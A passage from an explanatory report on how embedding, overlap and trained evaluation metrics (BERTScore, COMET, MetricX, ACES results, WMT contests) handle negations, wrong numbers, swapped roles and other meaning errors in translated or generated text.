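BERTScore's formula doesn't use word order. It matches each token to the most similar token in the other sentence, wherever that token appears. If embeddings didn't depend on context, "the police killed the gunman" and "the gunman killed the police" would get a perfect score of 1. Any difference in score has to come from the language model, which may embed "police" somewhat differently as the subject of "killed" than as its object.

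Zhang and colleagues tested this with PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a random true paraphrase scores higher than a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. BERTScore reached 0.685, compared with 0.527 for BLEU and 0.536 for ROUGE-L. On ordinary pairs of questions, BERTScore reached 0.761.

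The developers took this as evidence that BERTScore is robust, and its performance did drop much less than that of the word-overlap metrics. But an AUC of 0.685 still means that a false paraphrase scores higher than a true one in nearly a third of comparisons. A BERT model trained on such pairs reached 0.831, so the underlying model can represent the difference better than best-match pairing shows.

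Newer sentence embeddings also contain information about who did what to whom. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested this with simple sentences in which one person does something to another. The researchers trained a small model to rebuild each sentence's embedding from a list of who did what to whom. Its reconstructions explained between 93% and 97% of the variation in the real embeddings, for both ModernBERT and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. This held even when some nouns appeared in roles that they had never had in the training sentences. However, cosine similarity gives no special importance to this information.

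### A narrow band of high scores

In a test by Nikiema and colleagues, BERTScore gave unrelated texts an average score of 0.82. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh found that embeddings in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, crowd into one part of the space rather than spreading evenly in all directions, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. Li and colleagues cite this work for what they call the "over-similarity" of large pretrained embeddings.

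Where the band of scores falls depends on the model. In *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*, Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025) ran BERTScore with three language models on 60 pairs of short statements of what a software user wants. The scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Language model inside BERTScore | Same meaning, tiny change | Same meaning, half the words changed | Different meaning |
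|---|---|---|---|
| bert-base-uncased | 97 | 85 | 60 |
| roberta-large | 99 | 96 | 81 |
| deberta-large | 97 | 90 | 84 |

A score of 84 could therefore mean a decent paraphrase with one model and a different statement with another. The oldest of the three models separated the groups best, but each group had only 20 pairs, so this may not hold for other kinds of text. The pairs with different meanings were also not contradictions. One contrasted encrypting documents for security with compressing them to save space, which is easier to detect than a missing "not".

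The narrow band makes a score of 0.95 look better than it is and makes any fixed pass mark unreliable. It does not by itself rank a contradiction above a paraphrase, because compressing a scale doesn't change the order of the scores.

### Are cosine values arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, make a more fundamental objection. They studied simple recommender systems, which learn one embedding for each user and one for each item, such as a film. These systems predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product x · y of the two embeddings, and they are trained only to get these products right.

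Suppose a recommender system gives two films the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first number in every film embedding by 3 and divide the first number in every user embedding by 3, the product of each user embedding and film embedding stays the same, so the system makes the same predictions. But the two films now have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8.

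Steck and colleagues proved that one common way of training these systems leaves this scaling unconstrained. In an extreme case, the cosine between every pair of different items can be 0 without changing the model's predictions. Another common training method fixes the scaling, but they left open whether that scaling gives the best similarities. Their proof covers linear recommender models, and their experiment used simulated users and items. They expect similar or worse problems in deep language models but did not demonstrate them.

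Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training a model for one measure and then using another. If training forces every embedding to have a length of 1, as it does for many modern sentence-embedding models, the free scaling disappears. But he accepts that the problem is real when people train a model without this constraint and normalize its embeddings only afterwards. This appears to describe BERTScore, because BERT learned to predict missing words and BERTScore normalizes its embeddings later.

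Even where Bouhsine's defence succeeds, it shows only that the cosine has a definite value. A model trained only on unit-length embeddings could still place "withhold the drug" next to "administer the drug" if its training never required it to separate them.

### Is Euclidean distance better?

Nikiema and colleagues blame cosine similarity for much of the failure they observed. They report that replacing it with Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, improved results by 24% to 66% on the same embeddings. For embeddings of length 1 this can't change any ranking. Bouhsine gives the proof, which needs only one line of algebra:

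|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2(x · y) = 2 − 2cos(x, y)

A higher cosine always means a shorter distance. A negation with a cosine of 0.95 is at a distance of 0.32, and a paraphrase with a cosine of 0.92 is at 0.40, so the negation is still closer.

The text results agree with the algebra. With all-mpnet-base-v2, antonyms, negations and shuffled words scored an average of 0.82 with cosine and 0.83 with Euclidean distance.

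The reported gain comes entirely from computer code, where the embeddings may not have had a length of 1, so the two measures could have differed. The researchers changed working programs in ways that either kept the behaviour the same, such as renaming a variable, or altered it, such as swapping a plus for a minus. With embeddings from the CodeBERT model, switching to Euclidean distance lowered the average score of the altered programs from 0.999 to 0.758 (the reported 24%) and that of unrelated programs from 0.966 to 0.331 (the reported 66%). But it also lowered the score of the equivalent programs, from 0.998 to 0.688. The wider spread of scores can help in choosing a pass mark, but the altered programs still scored higher than the equivalent ones, and the same happened with a second model, GraphCodeBERT.

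### Do embeddings follow wording or meaning?

As the drug sentences illustrate, a test that compares reversals with paraphrases usually also compares small edits with large ones. Frias (2026) separated the two effects in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* by using four variants of each of 20 sentences: one faithful and one contrary in similar wording, and one faithful and one contrary in very different wording. He scored them with nine setups of recent embedding models.

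When he compared contrary sentences in similar wording with faithful ones in different wording, as an ordinary test would, the models did far worse than chance. The AUC was never above 0.04, and in 13 of 18 comparisons it was exactly 0, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement.

With the wording held equal, the AUC rose to between 0.44 and 0.815, depending on the model. The most direct comparison was between full reversals and paraphrases that kept the same share of the original words, and there the two strongest models reached 0.79 to 0.90. The better models' scores therefore do reflect a reversal, but they reflect the amount of rewording much more strongly. All nine setups separated similar from different wording almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.975.

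The study is small, with ten pairs in each cell, one annotator, and sentences from a single language model. But it helps explain why some researchers find that embeddings miss negation and others find that they capture some of it. The uncontrolled comparison is often the relevant one for scoring generated text, since a system's good outputs may be free paraphrases and its bad ones near-copies with a single error. One of Frias's examples changes "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to a sentence that begins "Administer the study drug". An embedding model in actual use gave the pair a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

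Frias also tried to correct for wording by combining the cosine with the share of words the two texts have in common. He fitted this correction to the sentences described above, then tested it unchanged on two other collections. It classified 75% of cases correctly on the first, with both classes weighted equally, but only 53% on the second, which came from a separate writing session and where guessing would give 50%. The correction failed on the second collection because the relationship between wording and meaning was different there.

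### Training metrics to separate contradictions

Developers can train an embedding model to push contradictions apart. An early method, counter-fitting, adjusts already trained word embeddings so that synonyms move together and antonyms move apart, but it needs existing lists of both. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, worked on whole sentences. They wrote a rule-based program that negates sentences, used it to build a dataset called CANNOT, and fine-tuned a sentence-embedding model and BLEURT on it. They report that both models did far better than existing metrics on negated sentences and kept their performance on other kinds of change. The training targets only negation, so there is no reason to expect the same gain when a sentence's subject and object are swapped.

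Li and colleagues' metric, MATCHA, covers a wider range. They trained it on about a million triplets, each with a reference, a correct candidate and an incorrect one. Training penalizes the model unless the correct candidate's cosine similarity with the reference exceeds the incorrect candidate's by at least 1. Scoring a new text requires only that text and a reference. MATCHA takes the text's word embeddings from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, passes each through a small network, and averages the results into one embedding for the text.

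The averages for correct and incorrect statements were 62.50 and 15.85 on TruthfulQA, and 64.77 and −9.76 on MultiNLI. Eight annotators also rated 600 pairs for similarity of meaning. MATCHA's agreement with their ratings was 45 out of 100, compared with 25 for SimCSE, 24 for BLEURT and 8 for BERTScore. This measure also penalizes a metric for using a different part of the scale than the annotators, which again lowers BERTScore's result considerably. The team also compared MATCHA with 23 embedding models, including some that lead a standard ranking for text similarity, and most gave similarly high scores to correct and contradictory statements.

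The choice of incorrect examples mattered more than their number. A version trained on about 300,000 triplets that included contradictions separated correct from incorrect statements by 34.72 points on MultiNLI and 23.37 on TruthfulQA. A version trained on about 700,000 triplets, with random texts as the incorrect examples, separated them by only 3.52 and 3.91 points. Training a model to reject irrelevant text evidently does little to help it reject contradictions.

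MATCHA's gains are smaller than they appear from the headline figures. The paper reports an improvement of 20.82% over BERTScore on TruthfulQA, but this is the difference between two score gaps, 23.33 and 2.51 points, not a difference in accuracy. Most of the test collections also supplied training data, except TruthfulQA and MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs from clinical notes. With the middle of the scale as the cut-off, MATCHA sorted correct from incorrect statements with an F1 score, averaged over the two classes, of 61.08 on TruthfulQA and 59.49 on MedNLI, compared with 74.51 on MultiNLI and about 50 for random guessing.

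MATCHA also cannot account for word order because its network, as the paper describes it, processes each token separately before averaging. "The police killed the gunman" and "The gunman killed the police" would therefore get the same embedding and a cosine similarity of 1. BERTScore partly avoids this weakness.

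## What do trained metrics learn from human ratings, and what do they overlook?

Embedding metrics use a fixed formula to turn embeddings into a score. A trained metric learns this step from translations that people have rated. If annotators deduct many points for a wrongly added "not", the metric can in principle learn to do the same, even when every other word matches the reference. How well it learns this depends on what the ratings record, how often each kind of error appears in the rated translations, and what else in a text predicts its rating.

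### Inside BLEURT, COMET and MetricX

All three metrics start from a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Developers add a *regression layer*, a small network that turns the model's embeddings into one number, and then train the combined model on rated translations.

| Metric | Language model | Texts it reads | Ratings it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | BERT | candidate and reference | human ratings of translations |
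| COMET-22 | XLM-RoBERTa | source, candidate and reference | direct assessment |
| MetricX-25 | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | candidate with the source, the reference or both | direct assessment and MQM |

The metrics also combine these texts differently. BLEURT processes the candidate and reference together. COMET processes the source, candidate and reference separately, condenses each into a single embedding, and passes a combination of the three to the regression layer. It can therefore detect a wrong digit only if the digit affects the embedding of the whole sentence. MetricX-25 takes its texts as one labelled passage that also names the two languages. COMETKiwi, a variant of COMET, uses the source and candidate but no reference.

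A metric that is given the source text may still make little use of it. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) found that metrics given both the source and the reference rely far more on the reference, as the challenge set *ACES* (2022) had already indicated.

### What the ratings record

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratings that WMT has collected over ten years. In *direct assessment* (DA), raters score each translation from 0 to 100. Most of these raters are not experts, but their scores cover nearly 50 language pairs. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), professional translators mark each error and label its category and severity. WMT25 used this scheme, deducting 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. A perfect translation scores 0, and a higher penalty total is worse. The MQM data cover only seven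 language pairs and start in 2020.

MQM handles the drug sentences better than word counting does. An annotator would probably mark "will" in place of "may" as a major error and deduct 5 points, however long the text. But the scale is coarse, because five misplaced commas would also lead to a 5-point deduction.

Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-25 in two stages. The first used only DA ratings, each converted to a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average. The second mixed MQM ratings with DA ratings rescaled to the same range. On English-to-German translations from 2024, a version trained in both stages ordered 55.7% of translation pairs the same way human experts did, compared with 50.4% for a version trained on DA alone. They also added a small share of artificial examples of errors that are too rare in the WMT data, including omissions and fluent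 text unrelated to the source.

### Why rare errors teach a metric little

Training changes the model to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how far its predictions are from the human ratings. The usual choice is the *mean squared error*:

loss = average of (predicted rating − human rating)²

As an invented example of a rare error, suppose that 1% of the fluent translations in the training data contain a wrong number, for which raters deduct 5 MQM points, and the other 99% are perfect. A model that can't tell right numbers from wrong ones has to predict the same rating for all of them. Squared error is lowest when it predicts the average, a deduction of 0.05 points, so it deducts 0.05 points instead of 5 from a translation with a wrong number.

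Training also puts little pressure on the model to improve. Ignoring the wrong numbers adds about 0.25 to the loss (0.01 × 0.99 × 25). If the human ratings also vary by about 3 points for reasons the model can't predict, that adds another 9. Learning to check every number would then reduce the loss by less than 3%.

### COMET's weak response to numbers and names

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) presents a way to find such blind spots without guessing in advance what they are. Amrhein and Sennrich had a translation model produce 100 different translations of each sentence. They scored each one with COMET, using the others in turn as stand-in references, and picked the translation with the highest average, a method called *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. If a metric hardly penalizes some kind of error, translations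 with that error will be picked more often than they should.

Some of the translations chosen with COMET had wrong numbers and names that most of the 100 candidates had got right. In one example, the German source said that a musician called Green left his band in 1970. The translation chosen with chrF++ kept the year, but the one chosen with COMET said 1980.

They then counted the errors across about 2,000 sentences translated between German and English. When BLEU or chrF++ was used to choose the translation, about 4.5% of the numbers were wrong. The rate was 7.2% with a COMET model trained on DA ratings and 16.6% with one trained on MQM ratings, so expert ratings did not solve the problem.

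In a second test, Amrhein and Sennrich made single changes to a correct human translation and recorded how much each change lowered its average COMET score.

| Change | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced | −0.024 | −0.011 |
| A whole number replaced | −0.064 | −0.040 |
| A whole name replaced | −0.122 | −0.103 |
| A whole noun replaced | −0.320 | −0.347 |
| An unrelated sentence | −1.277 | −1.560 |

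COMET gives an unrelated sentence a clearly low score, but replacing a number lowers the score much less than replacing an ordinary noun. For comparison, the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. A wrong year can therefore affect the COMET score less than the difference in word choice between two good translators. BLEU and chrF++ were instead more sensitive to numbers and names than to nouns.

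The stand-in references were imperfect, which might have hidden some errors. Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with two human references and found that scores dropped more for every kind of change, but changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number.

Adding examples of wrong numbers and names to the training data only partly fixed the problem in COMET, so their rarity is probably not the whole explanation. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to COMET's 640,000 training examples and lowered their ratings by a fixed penalty. With the largest penalty, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of number and name errors than to noun errors, but still not to a single wrong digit. The translations it chose also contained fewer wrong numbers than before. For German to English, they contained fewer than those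 chosen with chrF++ but more than those chosen with BLEU, and for English to German they contained more than either. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying language model gives different numbers very similar embeddings, which is hard to undo in later training.

Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment covers one metric and two translation directions, and other tests are more favourable to trained metrics. In the 2021 WMT contest, COMET usually scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich reply that real candidates rarely differ in only one respect, so a metric also has to weigh a wrong number against other faults. In *Robust MT Evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, Alves, Rei and colleagues tested metrics on generated translations with critical errors and found that newer metrics were getting better at recognising them.

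### Metrics that cannot see the translation

A metric can also agree with human ratings for reasons that have little to do with errors. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, studied this with *sentinel metrics*, which deliberately lack information needed to judge a translation. One receives only the candidate, one only the source, and one only the reference. They trained all three on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2022 in much the same way as other trained metrics, then ranked them alongside the entries in the 2023 contest.

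The source-only sentinel does not receive the translation it rates, so it can learn only that some sentences are harder to translate than others and that their translations usually get lower ratings. The candidate-only sentinel can rate a text's fluency and grammar, but without the source it cannot detect whether the text is a correct translation.

The table shows ranks for Chinese-to-English translation at the segment level, with ties. The first column of ranks compares all translations with each other. The second compares only translations of the same source text.

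| Metric | All translations | Same source only |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 2 |
| MetricX-23 | 2 | 3 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 14 (last) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 14 (last) |
| GEMBA-MQM (LLM judge) | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |
| BLEURT | 10 | 4 |

When all translations are compared together, each sentinel ranks above COMET, BLEURT and an LLM judge built on GPT-4. Across that year's six segment-level tests, the sentinel given only the candidate translation averaged 0.626 agreement with human ratings, compared with 0.622 for both COMET and BLEURT.

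Comparing translations of the same source removes most of this advantage. The source-only sentinel gives all of them the same score, so it falls to last place, and the LLM judge rises to first. WMT has since adopted grouping by source at the segment level, as Perrella and colleagues recommended.

The top trained metrics may have learned the same shortcuts. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with those of the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with the human ratings (0.650). For MetricX-23, the correlations were 0.690 and 0.625. These results suggest shared shortcuts but don't prove them, because the metrics and the sentinels have similar designs and share much of their training data. XCOMET-Ensemble may also use length as a shortcut, since it almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although annotators had rated many of those translations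 perfect or nearly so.

How far fluency alone can carry a metric also depends on the translation systems in the contest. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, split each system's MQM score into points lost for accuracy, a, and points lost for fluency, f. They measured the balance as

β = variance of a / (variance of a + variance of f)

Suppose three systems lose 1, 2 and 3 points for accuracy, and 2, 4 and 6 for fluency. The variances are 0.67 and 2.67, so accuracy contributes only 20% of the combined variance, and fluency accounts for most of the difference between the systems' human scores. A metric that judged only fluency would look excellent. If the fluency scores were closer together, the same metric would look poor. The balance varies considerably between WMT datasets, and recent ones have mostly favoured metrics that are sensitive to accuracy. Shayegh and Kazemi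 propose weighting the systems so that organisers can choose the balance deliberately.

### Unfamiliar languages

MQM ratings exist for few language pairs, so a trained metric has to apply what it learned from them to many others. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested whether metrics score consistently across languages. The researchers took 102 English sentences with human translations into nine languages and had GPT-4o insert major errors into the translations. Native speakers rejected unsuitable errors, and the researchers combined the rest to make translations with up to five errors each. Under MQM, a German and a Lao translation with three major errors each should get the same score.

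COMET gave different average scores to translations with the same number of errors in different languages, and the gaps grew as the number of errors rose. With one error per translation, the standard deviation of its average scores across the nine languages was 2.5% of their mean. With five errors, it was 7.6%. The same figure rose from 1.6% to 13.8% for BLEURT and from 7.6% to 16.2% for chrF, an overlap metric. These percentages depend on where the zero of each metric's scale lies, so they are more useful for following one metric than for comparing two. Converting scores to z-scores within each language helped a little, raising COMET's agreement with the known quality of simulated systems covering all nine languages from 0.89 to 0.93.

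Lavie and colleagues found a more basic failure in the 2025 WMT contest. Some translation systems used the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The organisers called a translation catastrophic if its human score was below 10 out of 100, and tested how well each scorer could identify these translations. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

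| Scorer | English to Egyptian Arabic | English to Bhojpuri | English to Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| Claude 4 (LLM judge) | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 18 | 8 |

In the Arabic column, the source-only sentinel scores 76% without receiving the translation, and the other scorers barely improve on that. MetricX-25 scores only one point higher, even though its input names the expected Arabic variety. The results are also optimistic, because the organisers gave each scorer the pass mark that produced its best result.

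### The 2025 contest

The contest compared 48 scoring systems across 16 language pairs, 14 of which had references. The system-level figures also depend on how closely a scorer's confidence that one translation system beats another matches people's confidence. The segment-level figures are the share of pairs of translations of the same passage that a scorer ranked as the annotator did, including ties. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

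| Scorer | Type | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | embedding | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | word-overlap (on characters) | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | embedding | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge, with reference | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| COMET-22 | trained | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | trained | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | trained | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.489 | 0.849 |
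| COMETKiwi | trained, no reference | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| Source-only sentinel | trained | 0.193 | 0.509 |

YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore, with extra weight for rare words. LLM judges led at ranking systems.

On segments, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore have only a small lead. YiSi-1 got about 56% of pairs right, and COMET-22 got about 54%. The source-only sentinel scores every pair as a tie, so its 0.193 is the share of pairs that the annotators tied. A coin toss would get half of the remaining pairs right, or about 40% of the total. The candidate-only sentinel got 49% right without using the source or the reference. That is more than halfway from the coin toss to the best metric, and better than COMETKiwi, which does use the source.

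Lavie and colleagues offered several possible reasons for the unusual order without settling on one. They had chosen source texts that were hard to translate. They had also used paragraphs, where earlier contests had mostly used sentences, and so had fewer segments per language pair. The contest covered a wider range of languages and translation quality than before. A simpler measure of system-level agreement gave nearly the same ranking. Some teams had also tuned their translation systems to metrics such as COMET, which lowered COMET's agreement with human ratings.

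The quality of the references also mattered. In three language pairs, annotators ranked the human references below many of the machine translations. The system-level agreement of the word-overlap and embedding metrics was 0.14 to 0.16 lower in these pairs than in the pairs with the best references. Several LLM judges that did not use references did better in those three pairs.

Two features of the method may also have affected the order. First, annotators rated only the half of the passages whose translations differed most from one another, and the organisers measured that difference with chrF, which could have made chrF's task easier. Second, most metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so the organisers count two scores as tied if the gap between them is small enough, and they set the cutoff for each metric at whatever value gives it its best result. Perrella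 and colleagues showed on 2023 data that this favours metrics with finely graded scores over those that give round numbers, as many LLM judges do. When they removed all pairs that humans had tied, GEMBA-MQM came second to last. Adding tiny random amounts to its scores moved it up to second place, although these amounts carried no information about the translations.

The sentinel results suggest one reason why evaluation systems misjudged fluent text with an irrelevant meaning in the contest's challenge sets. A metric that has learned to predict ratings largely from the candidate will give a well-written sentence a good score, even if its meaning doesn't match the source.

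### The 2026 contest

The 2026 contest covered 21 language pairs, eleven of them new (WMT, 2026). Annotators now saw three translations at once, marked the errors in each, and then scored each from 0 to 100. The references changed more, and are now machine translations that people have corrected or that a program has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). The program-selected references carry a risk for metrics. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the behaviour Amrhein and Sennrich induced on purpose arises on its own when a reference-free metric chooses among candidates from a multilingual pool.

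The contest also added a task in which scorers had to classify each segment as containing an error or not. This is closer to finding single serious errors, because a translation with one wrong dose should fail however good the rest is. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an LLM judge entered in the contest. Because the change in rating method made it hard to choose a pass mark, Garland and Berger preferred versions whose results changed little when the pass mark moved. They also had no rated translations into Northern Sámi, one of the new languages, and neither speaks it, so they made a practice set by inserting random errors into 1,000 segments.

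The organisers subtitled their findings on the contest "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", according to the reference list of *Hy-MT3*. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues reached a similar result with openly available language models of under 30 billion parameters. In a single pass, each model gives a score, lists the errors in MQM form and suggests corrections. At the system level, their scores agreed with human ratings better than those of trained metrics did.

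## Which factual errors pass under a high score?

The main evidence about which errors each metric misses comes from *ACES*, a challenge set that a team from Zurich and Edinburgh built for the 2022 WMT contest. It has 36,476 examples covering 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error. Each example contains a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The good translation may also contain mistakes, as long as it is better than the incorrect one.

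Each metric gets a score for each kind of error:

τ = (concordant − discordant) ÷ (concordant + discordant)

A pair is concordant if the metric scores the good translation higher, and discordant if it scores the incorrect translation higher or gives both the same score. The share of concordant pairs is (1 + τ) ÷ 2. BLEU's τ on mistranslations was −0.297, so it scored the good translation higher in about 35% of pairs. The table gives the 2022 results as percentages of concordant pairs.

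| Metric | Type | Added text | Missing text | Mistranslation | Term too specific | Term too general | Real-world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | word-overlap | 87 | 72 | 35 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| chrF | word-overlap (on characters) | 82 | 89 | 57 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| BERTScore | embedding | 94 | 88 | 64 | 45 | 41 | 52 |
| BLEURT | trained | 72 | 91 | 70 | 60 | 51 | 70 |
| COMET-22 | trained | 67 | 90 | 77 | 85 | 77 | 79 |
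| COMETKiwi | trained, no reference | 68 | 92 | 80 | 87 | 79 | 79 |

Mistranslations make up two thirds of all the pairs. They include wrong numbers, dates and names, and errors with ambiguous words, pronouns, connectives and modal verbs such as "might". The figures for this category are averages over kinds of error, so a kind with few pairs counts as much as one with many. When Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) weighted every pair equally in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, the shares rose slightly, to 39% for BLEU, 66% for BERTScore and 78% for COMET-22.

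BLEU gets 87% of pairs right in one column and 7% in another mainly because of how the team built the pairs. For added and missing text, they ran one translation program on a full sentence and on the same sentence with a phrase removed. The two translations differ only in that phrase, so an overlap metric only has to count the extra or missing words. For terms that are too specific or too general, the incorrect translation is the reference with one noun changed, while the good translation is a paraphrase. An overlap metric then nearly always scores the incorrect translation higher, as it did with the drug sentences.

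### Negations and opposite words

*ACES* has no set of negations. The test in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) reuses *ACES* pairs for most kinds of error, but it needed new pairs for negation and tense. The best evidence on negation therefore still comes from smaller experiments, in which BLEU and BERTScore rated negated sentences above sentences with synonyms. Similarity metrics trained on contradictions, such as MATCHA, have the best chance of catching a wrongly added "not".

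In an *ACES* example of opposite words, the reference is "I hated every bit of school!" The good translation replaces "hated" with "loathed", and the incorrect one replaces it with "loved". BLEU and ROUGE give both the same score because neither "loathed" nor "loved" is in the reference. An embedding metric can score "loathed" higher, but perhaps not by much, since opposites tend to have similar embeddings.

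The opposites belong to the real-world knowledge category, where correct scoring depends on how the meanings of words are related. If the reference says that a man was murdered, "a man died" must be true, but "a man was attacked" need not be, since someone could have poisoned him. If the reference mentions a dog, "pet" is acceptable and "cat" is not. BLEU got 12% of these pairs right, probably because it produced many ties. BERTScore got 52%, about what guessing would achieve. COMET-22 got 79%, so a model trained on human ratings does seem to capture some of these relations.

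### Numbers, dates and names

Current language models still get numbers and names wrong. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists errors in summaries of a research paper. Claude's summary mentioned eight metrics where the source paper reports seven, and Gemini's gave the name of a fact-checking method as "FactCheck" instead of "FaStFact".

In one *ACES* test, the reference has "November", the good translation has "Nov." and the incorrect one has "August". Neither matches "November" as a word, so BLEU cannot separate them, but chrF gives "Nov." credit for the letters it shares. In another test, the reference describes water flowing over a 100-foot-wide section of a levee. The good translation converts the width to 30.5 metres, and the incorrect one gives it as 100 metres. An overlap metric favours the incorrect translation because "100" also appears in the reference.

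The team grouped wrong numbers, dates, units and names with made-up words under the label "hallucination". BLEU got 29% of these pairs right, chrF 43%, BERTScore 47% and COMET-22 73%. A version of MetricX trained partly on MQM ratings did best, at 86%.

How easily a metric catches a wrong name depends on what the alternative is. *ACES* tests this at three levels, using the reference "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album":

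1. The incorrect translation is a copy of the good one with "Garza" in place of "Madonna".
2. The incorrect translation is the reference with "Garza" in place of "Madonna", and the good one is worded much like the reference.
3. The incorrect translation is the same as at level 2, but the good one is "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though".

At level 3, the incorrect translation shares ten of the reference's eleven words, so ROUGE-1 gives it 0.91 and the good translation only 0.55. The neural reference-based metrics have a milder form of this weakness. Their average scores fell steeply from level 1 to level 3, while those of reference-free metrics fell much less. This helps explain why metrics did well with swapped numbers in the 2021 WMT contest, which tested only the level 1 comparison.

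The team also collected real mistakes by translation programs and corrected each one in two ways. For example, one program gave a feathered dinosaur "crumbs" instead of claws, and the team corrected this once to "claws", the word in the reference, and once to "talons", a synonym. For errors like this, reference-based metrics picked the corrected translation about 11 percentage points less often when it used the synonym. For words that the program had left untranslated, the difference was 22 points. Reference-free metrics showed almost no difference.

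### Swapped roles and places

Some false sentences contain only words from the reference. One *ACES* reference says that a man was an invited speaker at a congress in Toronto in 1924, Oslo in 1932 and Zurich in 1936. The incorrect translation swaps the dates for Oslo and Zurich. It has the same 21 words in a different order, so ROUGE-1 gives it a perfect score of 1. The good translation, which calls him a guest speaker and lists the three years before the three cities, gets 0.62.

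No family of similarity metrics handles these swaps well. Overlap metrics that count longer runs of words deduct some points for the changed order, but they deduct more for a paraphrase. BERTScore can detect the swap only if its language model embeds "Oslo" differently next to a different year. Across all such pairs, reference-based metrics had an average τ of only 0.05, meaning they got about 52% right, while reference-free metrics got about 62%.

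Another *ACES* pair recommends coffee in the morning and chamomile tea in the evening. The incorrect version swaps the drinks but otherwise reads naturally. Most readers would notice because the advice is odd, but the Oslo and Zurich example has no such clue. Finding that error requires comparing who or what goes with which date.

### Inventions and omissions

Embedding and word-overlap metrics detected added text better than trained metrics did. BERTScore got 94% of the pairs right and BLEU 87%, compared with 67% for COMET-22 and only 23% for COMET-QE, a reference-free metric. Added text lowers the precision that BERTScore and BLEU calculate, but trained metrics have no built-in penalty for it. They may even score the longer text higher, because the incorrect translation in these pairs is a complete, natural sentence, while the good one translates a sentence with a piece cut out. This is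 a guess, but it fits the evidence that trained metrics rely heavily on fluency.

Overlap metrics succeed on this test, but they can still miss an invention in a long summary. Suppose a candidate copies a 100-word reference and adds a false ten-word sentence that shares no words with it. Its ROUGE-1 F1 score is 0.95, far higher than a faithful paraphrase would usually get, and its ROUGE-1 recall is 1.

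An omission can also make a text false. If a summary reduces "the drug is safe, except for people with kidney disease" to "the drug is safe", every remaining word is in the reference, but the claim is wrong for people with kidney disease. All the metrics in the table detected missing text in at least 72% of pairs, but the rest of the wording in those pairs was again the same.

### Terms that are too general or too specific

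Translating "car" as "BMW" adds a detail that the source does not support, while translating it as "vehicle" loses one. Someone who bought a car also bought a vehicle, but may not have bought a BMW. *ACES* therefore treats the broader term as the better choice when it compares a broader and a narrower term directly, as with "pet" and "labrador" for "dog".

In a negative sentence, replacing a term with a broader one, rather than a narrower one, can introduce an unsupported claim. "The drug does not interact with aspirin" does not entail "the drug does not interact with painkillers". To detect this error, a metric would need to know whether the sentence is negative as well as which words are more general than others.

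When the incorrect translation used too general a term, BERTScore got 41% of pairs right and COMET-22 got 77%. Some of these pairs are questionable. The team generated them automatically with WordNet, always using the first sense listed for a noun. In one example, they count "John's male offspring" as an error for "John's son", although the phrase is clumsy rather than false. The scores for this category therefore partly measure sensitivity to odd wording.

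### Later runs of the test

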